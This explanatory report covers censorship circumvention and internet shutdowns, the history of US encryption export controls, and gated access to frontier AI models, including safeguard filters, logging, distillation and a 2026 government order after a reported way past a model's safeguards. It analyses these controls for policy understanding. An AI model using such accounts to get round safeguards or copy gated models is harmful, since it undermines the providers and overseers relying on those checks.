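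The new VPN users soon visited other blocked sites too. The number of new Twitter accounts in mainland China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. Almost 80% of the accounts the new Twitter users first followed belonged to entertainers or athletes, but within a day or so the new users were discussing Hong Kong about as often as established users. Readers also opened blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages about 160,000 more times than in the previous week, including pages on the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Interest in the Hong Kong protests doesn't explain the rise in Twitter accounts, because new accounts didn't rise similarly in Hong Kong itself or on the first two days of the protests.

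Most of the new users wanted their photographs back. Google's users had time to move to Chinese services, but Instagram had no close Chinese equivalent, and its users lost access in the middle of conversations.

Even so, the firewall remained effective for most people. Before the block, about 0.026% of mainland internet users posted on Twitter each day, compared with about 1.7% in Hong Kong. In response, the government had made VPNs much less reliable by January 2015, and some of the new users must have given up. Others stayed, and when the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, people who had joined Twitter in the week after the block were still discussing him there in unusual numbers.

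### What changed in China by 2026

China has since relied more on fear. In 2017 Apple removed many VPN apps from its Chinese store at the government's request, and a court sentenced a man to five and a half years in prison for selling VPN services. In 2023 police in Hebei province confiscated more than a million yuan, about $145,000, that a programmer had earned by working for a foreign company through a VPN. Such cases are rare. The government has never tried to stop everyone from using VPNs, because businesses still need access to foreign sites.

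Users are also less anonymous than they were. Platforms have displayed each user's province since 2022, and since 2023 the largest have shown the real names of influential users who write on subjects such as politics and finance. In July 2025 the government introduced a national online identity, voluntary so far, which lets people log in to many services with one state-issued credential. Platforms also rely far more on software to find forbidden posts than they did in 2011, and since 2023 the rules have required that Chinese chatbots not give forbidden answers.

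Crises still weaken the system. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2020) found that people who followed news of the pandemic closely also came across unrelated politically sensitive material. In November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in a locked-down part of Ürümqi, videos spread faster than censors could delete them, and crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against censorship and Covid restrictions. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The protests probably hastened this, although the virus was already spreading out of control. The police then quietly detained participants, and the protests did not grow into a wider movement.

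### What access does where nobody filters it

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) offers the broadest evidence that the technology China's leaders work so hard to control can threaten rulers. It combines surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 with maps of 3G, the first mobile network fast enough for ordinary web browsing and video. Within each country, it compares regions that got 3G earlier with those that got it later.

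In an average region, 39% of the population gained access to 3G over the decade, and this reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. At that rate, going from no coverage to full coverage would reduce confidence by about 6 points. Older 2G networks, which carried little more than calls and texts, had no such effect. Guriev and colleagues also used lightning frequency as an instrumental variable for 3G coverage, because frequent strikes damage equipment and delay new networks, and got similar results.

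As 3G spread, confidence in government fell only where the internet was uncensored, and it fell most where governments controlled newspapers and television but not the web. Zhuravskaya, quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia's Mixed Censorship Model Is a Boon for Online Activism* (2020), said that in countries that censor the internet "there is no relationship". Censorship may not fully explain this, because people in those countries may be afraid to tell a pollster that they have lost confidence, as Kuran's theory would predict. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised confidence, so honest governments had little reason to filter.

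*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines whether VK, Russia's main social network, contributed to the protests that followed the country's fraudulent parliamentary election of December 2011. On the first weekend, people protested in 133 of the 625 cities studied.

VK's founder, Pavel Durov, launched it in 2006 among his fellow students in St Petersburg, who told their friends at home. Cities that had sent more students to the university in Durov's years therefore had more VK users in 2011. They should otherwise have resembled cities that sent more students a few years earlier or later. Enikolopov and colleagues used this chance difference as an instrument and estimated that 10% more VK users made a protest 4.6 percentage points more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19%. These are the figures as first published, and the researchers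 later issued an *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"*.

VK seems to have done this by helping people who were already angry find one another, rather than by turning people against the government. Where more people used it, the ruling party did slightly better in elections, and people were less likely to say beforehand that they would protest. In larger cities, protests were rarer where users were split between VK and Facebook, even though people discussed the fraud on both networks. This suggests that the Chinese censors who deleted news of gatherings had chosen the posts that were more dangerous to the government.

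Russia's rulers apparently drew a similar conclusion. Durov lost control of VK in 2014, companies close to the state now own it, and the government blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022.

### Switching the internet off

If social networks help protesters organise, cutting them off should prevent protest. Governments have tried this on very different scales.

| Place | What the authorities cut | How long | What followed |
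|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | Internet and mobile phone networks nationwide | About five days for the internet | The president resigned two weeks after the cut |
| Nepal, September 2025 | 26 social media and messaging platforms | Less than a week | The prime minister resigned five days after the ban |
| Iran, January 2026 | Nearly all internet access, and many phone calls | Almost total for most of three weeks | The government survived the protests |
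| Central Delhi, July 2026 | Mobile internet within 1.5 kilometres of a protest | Just over two days | A challenge in the Delhi High Court |

#### Egypt

Egypt's government cut the internet and mobile networks early on 28 January 2011, after three days of protests against President Hosni Mubarak. The protests in Cairo had centred on Tahrir Square, but that day they broke out all over the city, and by 6 p.m. protesters had overwhelmed the police. Mubarak called in the army, which stayed largely neutral, and he resigned on 11 February.

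*Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour, 2017) argues that the shutdown made the unrest worse. In a summary quoted by CBS News, Hassanpour says the shutdown drew in people who had been unaware of the protests or uninterested in them, and forced people to meet face to face. Someone who could not telephone a relative had to go out and look for them. *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'* (Gerbaudo, 2013) also says the blackout mobilised people.

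In an earlier draft, Hassanpour explained the effect with a version of Granovetter's threshold model in which people decide whether to protest based on the share of their contacts who are protesting. Suppose someone will protest once 30% of their contacts do. Two of their ten contacts are protesting, so they stay at home. If a shutdown cuts them off from five of the eight who are not protesting, two of their remaining five contacts are protesting, which is 40%, and they join. If it cuts them off from the two protesters instead, the share falls to zero and they are even less likely to join. The model therefore shows that a shutdown can spread a protest, but not that it usually will.

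The draft counted eight separate protests in Cairo after the shutdown. The technology writer Tom Slee (2011) reviewed it and found the argument valuable but unconvincing, because the events were open to many interpretations. One interpretation is that crowds would have come out of mosques across the city even if every phone had worked, because 28 January was a Friday and organisers had already called for a "day of rage" after midday prayers.

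Hassanpour's finding, if correct, need not contradict the Russian one. Enikolopov and colleagues compared cities where VK's popularity had differed for years, whereas Egyptians suddenly lost something they relied on, in the middle of a crisis. Protest may be less common in a society that never had social media and still increase when a society loses it overnight.

#### India

India has had far more shutdowns than Egypt. Human Rights Watch's *India Internet Shutdowns Hurt Vulnerable Communities* (2023) reports that India had shut down the internet more often than any other country since 2018, though the campaign group Access Now counted one more shutdown in Myanmar than in India in 2024. *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) compared Indian shutdowns with records of protest and found that they were much more strongly associated with increases in violent action than in peaceful protest.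 Rydzak suggests that a peaceful march takes planning, which a shutdown disrupts, while a riot needs hardly any. However, when the state also used violence during a shutdown, peaceful protest tended to increase.

Officials often order a shutdown because they expect a riot, so some of the violence would have happened anyway. But the results give them little reason to think that shutdowns prevent violence.

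The harm from shutdowns is easier to establish, and it falls mainly on the poor. About 96% of Indian internet subscribers go online by phone, so cutting mobile internet disconnects nearly all internet users in the area. Human Rights Watch says that people collecting subsidised grain must confirm their identity through an online biometric check, and that rural families could go hungry for days when the connection fails. Shutdowns also interrupt banking and a public employment programme.

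India's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the government must publish its shutdown orders and may not suspend the internet indefinitely. Shutdowns have continued, though some now cover a much smaller area. Azim's *Cost of Access* describes how the home ministry suspended mobile internet around Jantar Mantar, Delhi's traditional protest site, on 23 July 2026, while students were protesting about exam irregularities. Tech Policy Press' *India's CJP Protests Meet Internet Shutdowns and Pervasive Surveillance* calls such measures routine and says the state combines them with automated biometric surveillance. A shutdown this small leaves most of the city online, but the protesters lose live updates and emergency calls.

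#### Nepal

Nepal's government fell five days after it banned social media, and the timing suggests that the ban was the cause. On 4 September 2025 it ordered 26 platforms blocked, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because they had not registered under new rules. On 8 September thousands of mostly young people marched on parliament in Kathmandu. Police opened fire, and 19 people died that day. The government lifted the ban that night, but on 9 September crowds burned parliament and politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 70 people died in all.

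People were angry before the ban. For weeks, young Nepalis had been sharing videos that contrasted the luxuries of politicians' children with the lives of ordinary families. Nepal had few jobs for them, and the same three ageing leaders had taken turns as prime minister for a decade. The order of events suggests that the killings contributed more to Oli's fall than the ban did. The government lifted the ban on the first night, yet the next day's protests were far more destructive.

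The ban still mattered, because it gave people with many different grievances the same reason to be angry at the same time. It hurt even people with no interest in politics, because millions of Nepalis work abroad and their families used WhatsApp and Facebook to talk to them. The ban was also poorly designed as a means of control, because TikTok, where many of the videos had appeared, had registered and stayed online for protesters to use. After Oli's fall, thousands of protesters used Discord, one of the platforms he had blocked, to debate who should lead an interim government.

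Nepal might have had an uprising that year even without the ban. Five weeks after Oli resigned, youth protests that had begun over water and power cuts led to the fall of Madagascar's president. But the ban probably determined when Nepal's uprising began. It is also a better example of backlash than Egypt's shutdown, because the protesters named the ban as one of their grievances.

#### Iran

Iran's government cut the country off far more thoroughly. Protests began on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran closed their businesses over the collapse of the currency. They soon spread across the country, with protesters demanding an end to the Islamic Republic. On the evening of 8 January 2026, when the crowds were largest, the authorities cut almost all internet access and many phone connections. Security forces killed most of the protests' victims that night and the next.

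The blackout hid the scale of the killing while it was happening. Families could not find out whether relatives were alive, and people in one city could not learn what was happening in another. People sent some videos out through smuggled terminals for Starlink, an American satellite internet service, although the government jammed the signal and searched for the terminals. The videos included footage of families looking through rows of body bags at a mortuary near Tehran.

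The authorities later reported 3,117 dead. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based group, had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February, and some other estimates were several times higher. The estimates vary so widely partly because the blackout made it harder to record deaths and easier to pressure families into silence.

By late January the protests had largely stopped and the government was still in power. Gunfire and mass arrests did much more to clear the streets than the blackout, which had already begun when large crowds came out again on 9 January. The blackout probably helped by making it harder for people to regroup and by delaying outrage at pictures of the killings. Egypt's blackout was also severe, but its army did not fire on the crowds as Iran's security forces did.

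The protests had begun over the economy, and the shutdown was expensive because many small Iranian businesses sold their goods through Instagram and similar services. The government had an incentive to restore access to the people it needed most, and it could do so with "white" SIM cards, which bypassed its filters and which it had issued for years to some officials and favoured journalists. In November 2025, the social network X began showing where accounts were based, and many Iranians learned how common these cards were. Some public defenders of internet restrictions turned out to have unfiltered access, which caused widespread anger only weeks before the protests began.

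## Export controls on encryption

The VPNs that let Chinese users get past the Great Firewall rely on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 2000 the US government tightly restricted exports of strong encryption so that it could keep reading foreign messages, though Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. These export controls are the closest legal precedent for controlling the weights of AI models, because the government was trying to restrict software, which, like weights, people can copy for almost nothing.

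### Keys and munitions

An encryption program scrambles a message using a key, which is a secret number. Computers store numbers as bits, each of which is 0 or 1, so a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If the program has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try the keys one by one, and on average finds the right one about halfway through.

Each bit added to a key doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to search. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 72,000 trillion, which is 2¹⁶ or 65,536 times as many. The sender barely notices the difference, because using a longer key takes almost no extra computation.

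American law treated encryption as a munition. After the Second World War nearly all buyers of encryption were armed forces and governments, as Diffie and Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005). An exporter needed a State Department licence for each product and customer. The department took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The department could refuse a licence even if the customer could easily buy the same thing elsewhere, and no court could review the decision.

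Export controls on encryption made less sense once banks and companies needed it too. Officials could not separate civilian products from military ones by the strength of their encryption, because a system that protects a billion-dollar transfer can protect a top-secret message equally well.

The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study that Congress requested, says the government's two aims were to delay the spread of strong encryption and to keep some influence over what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose access to foreign messages whatever they did.

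### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve mass-market software for export if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The National Research Council could find no technical basis for this number and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks could get stronger encryption, and the foreign branches of American companies usually could too.

Researchers soon showed how weak 40-bit keys were. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, then built a machine to show that 56-bit keys were also too short. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data, used 56-bit keys. In January 1999, EFF announced an even faster key search (EFF, 1999).

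| Date | Key length | Equipment | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few larger computers in France | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | One $83,000 graphics computer at MIT | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 workstations at Berkeley | 3.5 hours |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | EFF's machine, which cost less than $250,000 | 56 hours |
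| January 1999 | 56 bits | EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours 15 minutes |

The MIT computer tried about 830,000 keys a second, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,700 years. Two and a half years later, EFF's machine tried 88 billion keys a second. It was lucky to find the right 56-bit key after trying about a quarter of them, but it could have tried them all in nine and a half days. At the same speed, trying every 40-bit key would take 12.5 seconds, and trying every 128-bit key would take about 10²⁰ years.

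### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. By his own account, he hurried it out because of a Senate bill that urged communications companies to make sure the government could read their customers' messages. The release was therefore partly a backlash against proposed government control. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated Zimmermann for more than a year, but the government dropped the case in 1996 without explanation.

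Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a book in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. The government did not try to stop the book, although it still claimed the right to control the same code on a disk. It had drawn the same distinction in 1994, ruling that a cryptography textbook could be exported freely but a disk containing the book's programs could not. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages to produce a working copy of a later version of PGP.

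In 1993 the government tried offering stronger encryption on condition that it could still listen. Its Clipper chip encrypted telephone calls with an 80-bit key, which would take about 17 million times as long to find as a 56-bit one. Two federal agencies would each hold half of the information needed to unlock a chip, and would give it to officials who had legal authority for a wiretap.

The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in 1994, but hardly anyone wanted it. Foreign customers had reason to avoid telephones whose calls American officials could decrypt. The same year, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw. The chip sent out data that identified it to the authorities, but protected this data with only a 16-bit check. A user could therefore get forged data past the check after about 65,536 attempts, and use the strong encryption without giving the government access.

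### Bernstein's case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn data of any size into a short fingerprint. He wrote a program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish his paper, his source code or his English explanation of the code. After he sued, it dropped the licence requirement for the paper.

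In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations. It therefore treated the export rules as a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking, much like the press licensing that Milton attacked. The rules gave officials unlimited discretion, set no deadline once an application went to the president, and allowed no appeal to a court.

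The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow and that much software expresses nothing. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool, since most people who obtain it want to keep messages secret and have no interest in reading the code.

In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the export rules before the rehearing. The best-known decision that code is speech is therefore not a binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the US Constitution's free-speech guarantee protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

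### The relaxation of 1999 and 2000

The government loosened the controls slowly. From 1997 it let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that let officials recover keys. In September 1998, two months after EFF's demonstration, it relaxed the rules for 56-bit products generally, but by then customers expected 128-bit encryption.

By September 1999, a bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. That month the government announced that it would change the rules itself. From January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single review. People who published open-source encryption code only had to notify the government. Sales to foreign governments and sales of equipment for large communications networks remained under tighter control.

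Diffie and Landau think the internet was the most obvious reason the rules were loosened, because online commerce needed encryption. Another reason was that open-source software had no single manufacturer for officials to regulate. Even the armed forces had a reason to want looser rules, because they hoped to save money by buying commercial software and needed it to be secure.

### Whether the controls worked

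Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of export controls on AI, treats the encryption controls as a failure because knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software until the government gave up. Although the controls did not last, they probably gave intelligence officials the delay they had wanted.

The National Research Council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, because American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales and few foreign companies sold everyday software with encryption built in. Anyone determined to find strong encryption could download it, but most people used whatever came with their browser or word processor. The extra effort of finding and downloading it is the kind of friction Roberts describes in China.

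Critics replied that good foreign products were plentiful. One survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, and a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the foreign ones were as good as the American ones. But the council examined brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found serious weaknesses. One British product accepted keys of a single character, though its manual recommended at least six. Six characters drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits give 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible keys, roughly 1/500 of the number the American export limit allowed. The council did not think American products were necessarily better.

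Encryption was also rare inside the United States, where it was legal. People may not have cared much about it, but the export rules also weakened the products that Americans used, so its rarity there is only limited evidence of low demand.

The export controls could not stop major powers from using their own codes, but they probably helped the NSA by keeping most of the world's ordinary traffic unencrypted. Diffie and Landau point out that interception equipment must decide in a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording, and even weak encryption prevents this if enough people use it. A machine as fast as EFF's would take about six seconds on average to find a 40-bit key, so it could unlock only about 14,000 messages a day.

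Only the agencies know how much they learned from this extra access. But Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

### What the controls cost

Nobody knows how much business American companies lost. Estimates of the affected market ran from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions, and the National Research Council could not narrow the range.

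The damage to security at home is clearer. Making two versions of a program was expensive, so companies often sold Americans the same weak version they exported. Netscape offered 128-bit encryption in the boxed version of its popular web browser but only 40-bit encryption in the downloadable version. Most Americans chose the download because it was more convenient.

The licensing process caused further harm. One company waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. The export rules had hampered another company's use of encryption at an office in China, where intruders broke in and apparently copied its computer files.

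The export rules also limited the keys that two computers use to agree on a shared secret to 512 bits. These keys have to be much longer than ordinary ones, because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every value. To comply, programmers in the 1990s gave web software an "export-grade" mode. Many never removed it, so some software remained weak after the rules ended.

In March 2015 researchers announced a weakness called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept the traffic between a browser and a website could trick them into using an export-grade key, then break it within hours for about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the encrypted websites that browsers trusted, including the NSA's public site, still accepted such keys. Two months later, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a similar weakness, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), which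 affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. After a week of preparatory calculation, the researchers could break many connections in about a minute each.

FREAK also depended on mistakes in browsers, and programmers had 15 years to delete the old code. But without the export rules, there would have been no export-grade mode for an attacker to use.

### How far the parallel with model weights holds

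In January 2025 the US government placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. A new administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main requirements took effect.

AI model weights, like encryption software, are easy to copy, which makes export controls on them hard to enforce. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that published weights are more like encryption than like uranium-enrichment centrifuges, and that governments should control hardware instead. The National Research Council made a similar distinction thirty years earlier. It thought officials could control encryption hardware much like other munitions, but that software was harder to control because a disk containing it looked like any other disk.

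Foreign supply may weaken export controls on AI more than it weakened those on encryption. In the 1990s few foreign companies could offer a finished alternative to American software, but Chinese companies already publish capable models. Controls on American weights alone might therefore delay foreign access less than the controls on browsers did.

Rules aimed at foreigners can also harm users at home. The June 2026 order did so because Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign customers from American ones.

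A company that wanted to publish weights could claim a right to free speech, as Bernstein did, but its case would be weaker. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that people write source code for other people to read, and nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation of an idea. A licensing law with clear criteria, deadlines and access to a court would also avoid the faults that decided Bernstein's case. Exporting weights as a book would be impractical too. Snuffle filled fewer than four printed pages, while the 2.8 trillion weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 billion pages at a thousand weights per page.

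Encryption software and frontier AI differ most in cost. One programmer could write PGP, but Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass a billion dollars by 2027. Training also needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to track than a file.

By one estimate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the same performance would take an eighth as much computing after two years, so a rival that cannot match the newest AI model may soon be able to build the equivalent of an older one.

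AI companies can also keep a model on their own servers and control who uses it, instead of handing over a copy. This would not have suited encryption, because people who sent their messages to someone else's computer to be encrypted would have had to trust its owner with the contents. They needed their own copy of the software, and Netscape could not withdraw a browser once someone had downloaded it.

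## Gated access to frontier AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A company that offers one only through gated access can change the terms of use overnight or shut the model down, as Anthropic did on 12 June 2026.

### How gating works

The weights stay on servers run by the developer or a partner cloud company, so customers can copy or alter only the model's answers.

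To send a request, a customer needs an account, which the provider can tie to a phone number, a bank card or a company's registration. The provider can refuse whole countries by checking where the connection and the payment come from. Anthropic does not sell its models in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies that are more than half Chinese-owned. A VPN can disguise a customer's location, but a foreign bank card is harder to get, so these checks mostly hinder access rather than prevent it. They reveal little about a customer's nationality, which became a problem in June 2026.

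Software then examines the request, and often the answer, for signs of a forbidden use. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it passed requests on sensitive topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of simply refusing them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the redirected requests were harmless.

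Nearly all of the flagged sessions were probably harmless. If 100 sessions in every million are dangerous, and a filter catches 95 of these but flags 4% of all sessions, it flags 40,000 per million, of which 39,905 are harmless. When misuse is this rare, a filter has to be extremely accurate to avoid inconveniencing many honest people.

Providers can loosen the filters for people they have vetted. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme, expanded in October, that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access with less blocking.

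Anthropic also stores prompts and answers from its strongest models for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts previously let them leave no record. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. A few approved employees may read a conversation if it shows signs of serious harm or if the customer asks them to in writing, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. Since November, enterprise customers have been able to keep the prompts and answers on their own servers, as Bonifacic reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026).

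If the provider finds a problem in its logs, it can close the account, tighten the filters or switch the model off. None of this works against someone who steals the weights, because a thief gets the model without the accounts, filters or logs. Customers can also try to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Limits on requests slow this down, though someone with many accounts can get round them.

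### Shevlane's case for structured access

OpenAI tried a cruder method in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only a small version. It published three larger versions over the next nine months and said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two young computer scientists had published their own version of the largest model.

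Shevlane does not count this as structured access, because anyone could modify the versions that OpenAI published. The smaller versions were also worse at everything, not just at writing fake news.

*Structured access* starts from the fact that a model's weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the model in certain ways without giving them a copy of the weights.

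Publishing information cannot be undone, and it is hard to publish just enough for the good uses. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. The file was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot, including its offensive output.

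A developer that keeps its model private can set rules for its use as well as build safeguards into the software. For GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI allowed uses such as picking keywords out of a passage, banned spam, and judged uses such as writing social media posts case by case. A company that knows its customer can often distinguish spam from an honest advertisement, even where the model may not be able to. Shevlane also suggests that outside researchers could study a private model by sending its developer a testing program to run. This would recover some of the openness lost when a company keeps its weights private.

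#### Does it centralise power?

Critics object that gated access puts developers in charge. Shevlane proposes that governments regulate access, and also argues that publishing a model would not spread the kind of power that worries the critics. In the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's terms, people who download a model gain a freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how others use it. If democratising AI means letting people decide together how society uses it, publishing the weights makes this harder, because nobody can enforce the decision.

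The distinction is sound, but Hohfeld also used the term "immunity" for not being subject to someone else's power. People who have downloaded a model have something close to an immunity, because their copy keeps working whatever its developer or a government later decides. Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026 that they had no such immunity.

Shevlane also doubts that people with little power would gain most from unrestricted AI. Handcuffs are widely available, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them. Similarly, an employee cannot simply decide to use surveillance software on the boss.

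This argument is persuasive for surveillance but less so for tools that people can use without authority. Luther's followers did not need to hold office to benefit from a pamphlet. A model that finds flaws in software may help a small charity more than a bank that already employs security experts.

Shevlane adds that gating could keep AI from governments that want it for repression. This could work only if those governments do not control access themselves.

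### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but restricted access much more tightly than usual. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers could have used the model to find flaws too, so Anthropic did not offer it to the public.

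Instead, Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The arrangement, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their systems before other developers produced similar models. It promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

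The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June, when Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). This is good evidence that the model could find flaws, but a flaw remains dangerous until somebody repairs it and users install the repair. Woodward and Rogoyski think that AI may be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. The head start may therefore have helped less than one would expect from the number of flaws found.

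Woodward and Rogoyski also suspect that AI companies publicise the dangers of their models partly to attract investment. That may be one motive, but the flaws were real, since the maintainers of OpenBSD and other programs confirmed and patched them.

Anthropic chose the participants itself. Most of the launch partners were large American companies, which made sense because so many people depend on their software. But this also gave already powerful companies the best security tool first. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such projects.

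### Two orders in June

#### The executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It opens by praising his administration for cutting regulation, but it also directs officials to design, by 1 August, a voluntary system for examining powerful models before release.

Under the system described in Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), developers could ask whether a model was powerful enough to be covered, give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

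The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models (quoted in Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). But the disclaimer covered only what that part of the order authorised, so the government kept its powers under other laws and used one of them ten days later.

#### The ban on foreign users

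On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of a new model: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies. On 12 June it received a government letter barring every foreign national from both versions, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to exclude only foreigners, so everyone lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts.

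The letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that somebody had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Before the launch, the company had tested those safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others, and had warned that no developer could make them perfect.

Anthropic argued that the report did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. The company had an interest in reversing the recall. The government published neither the order nor its reasons at the time, so outsiders could not compare the two sides' evidence.

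Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely legal basis for the letter, which reportedly came from the commerce secretary. The Act is the main US law on exporting technology with both civilian and military uses. It lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent many such "is-informed" letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

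A letter that barred all foreigners from a product with no previous export restrictions was unprecedented. It covered foreigners living in America because US export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their own country. If Anthropic was right that the concern was cybersecurity, it is unclear how that concern related to weapons of mass destruction.

The government also did not explain why it had acted against Anthropic alone. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, so some people suspected that officials were singling it out. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department could have ended the speculation by describing the threat and explaining what Anthropic had to do about it.

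The controls, which LeCun compared to a ban on the printing press, lasted 18 days, until the government lifted them on 30 June. During June the Commerce Department also authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The controls went further than the old encryption rules in one respect, because they restricted the use of a service that stayed on the provider's servers, whereas the encryption rules restricted sending copies of software abroad.

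The order may have a lasting effect on how companies identify their users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If providers start asking for passports, a future order could exclude foreigners without inconveniencing Americans. That would make the order easier to obey, but it would also remove the risk of a backlash from American users, which might otherwise make officials hesitate to issue it.

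#### Who picks the first users

OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request. In July, CNBC reported that officials would choose who got access to frontier models, but the White House denied this.

These accounts may differ less than they seem to. Under the executive order, officials were already helping developers choose early users, so the remaining question was who would have the final say. A developer can legally turn down a voluntary request, but it may not feel free to when the same government has just forced a competitor to withdraw its best products.

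### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released new versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that both use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

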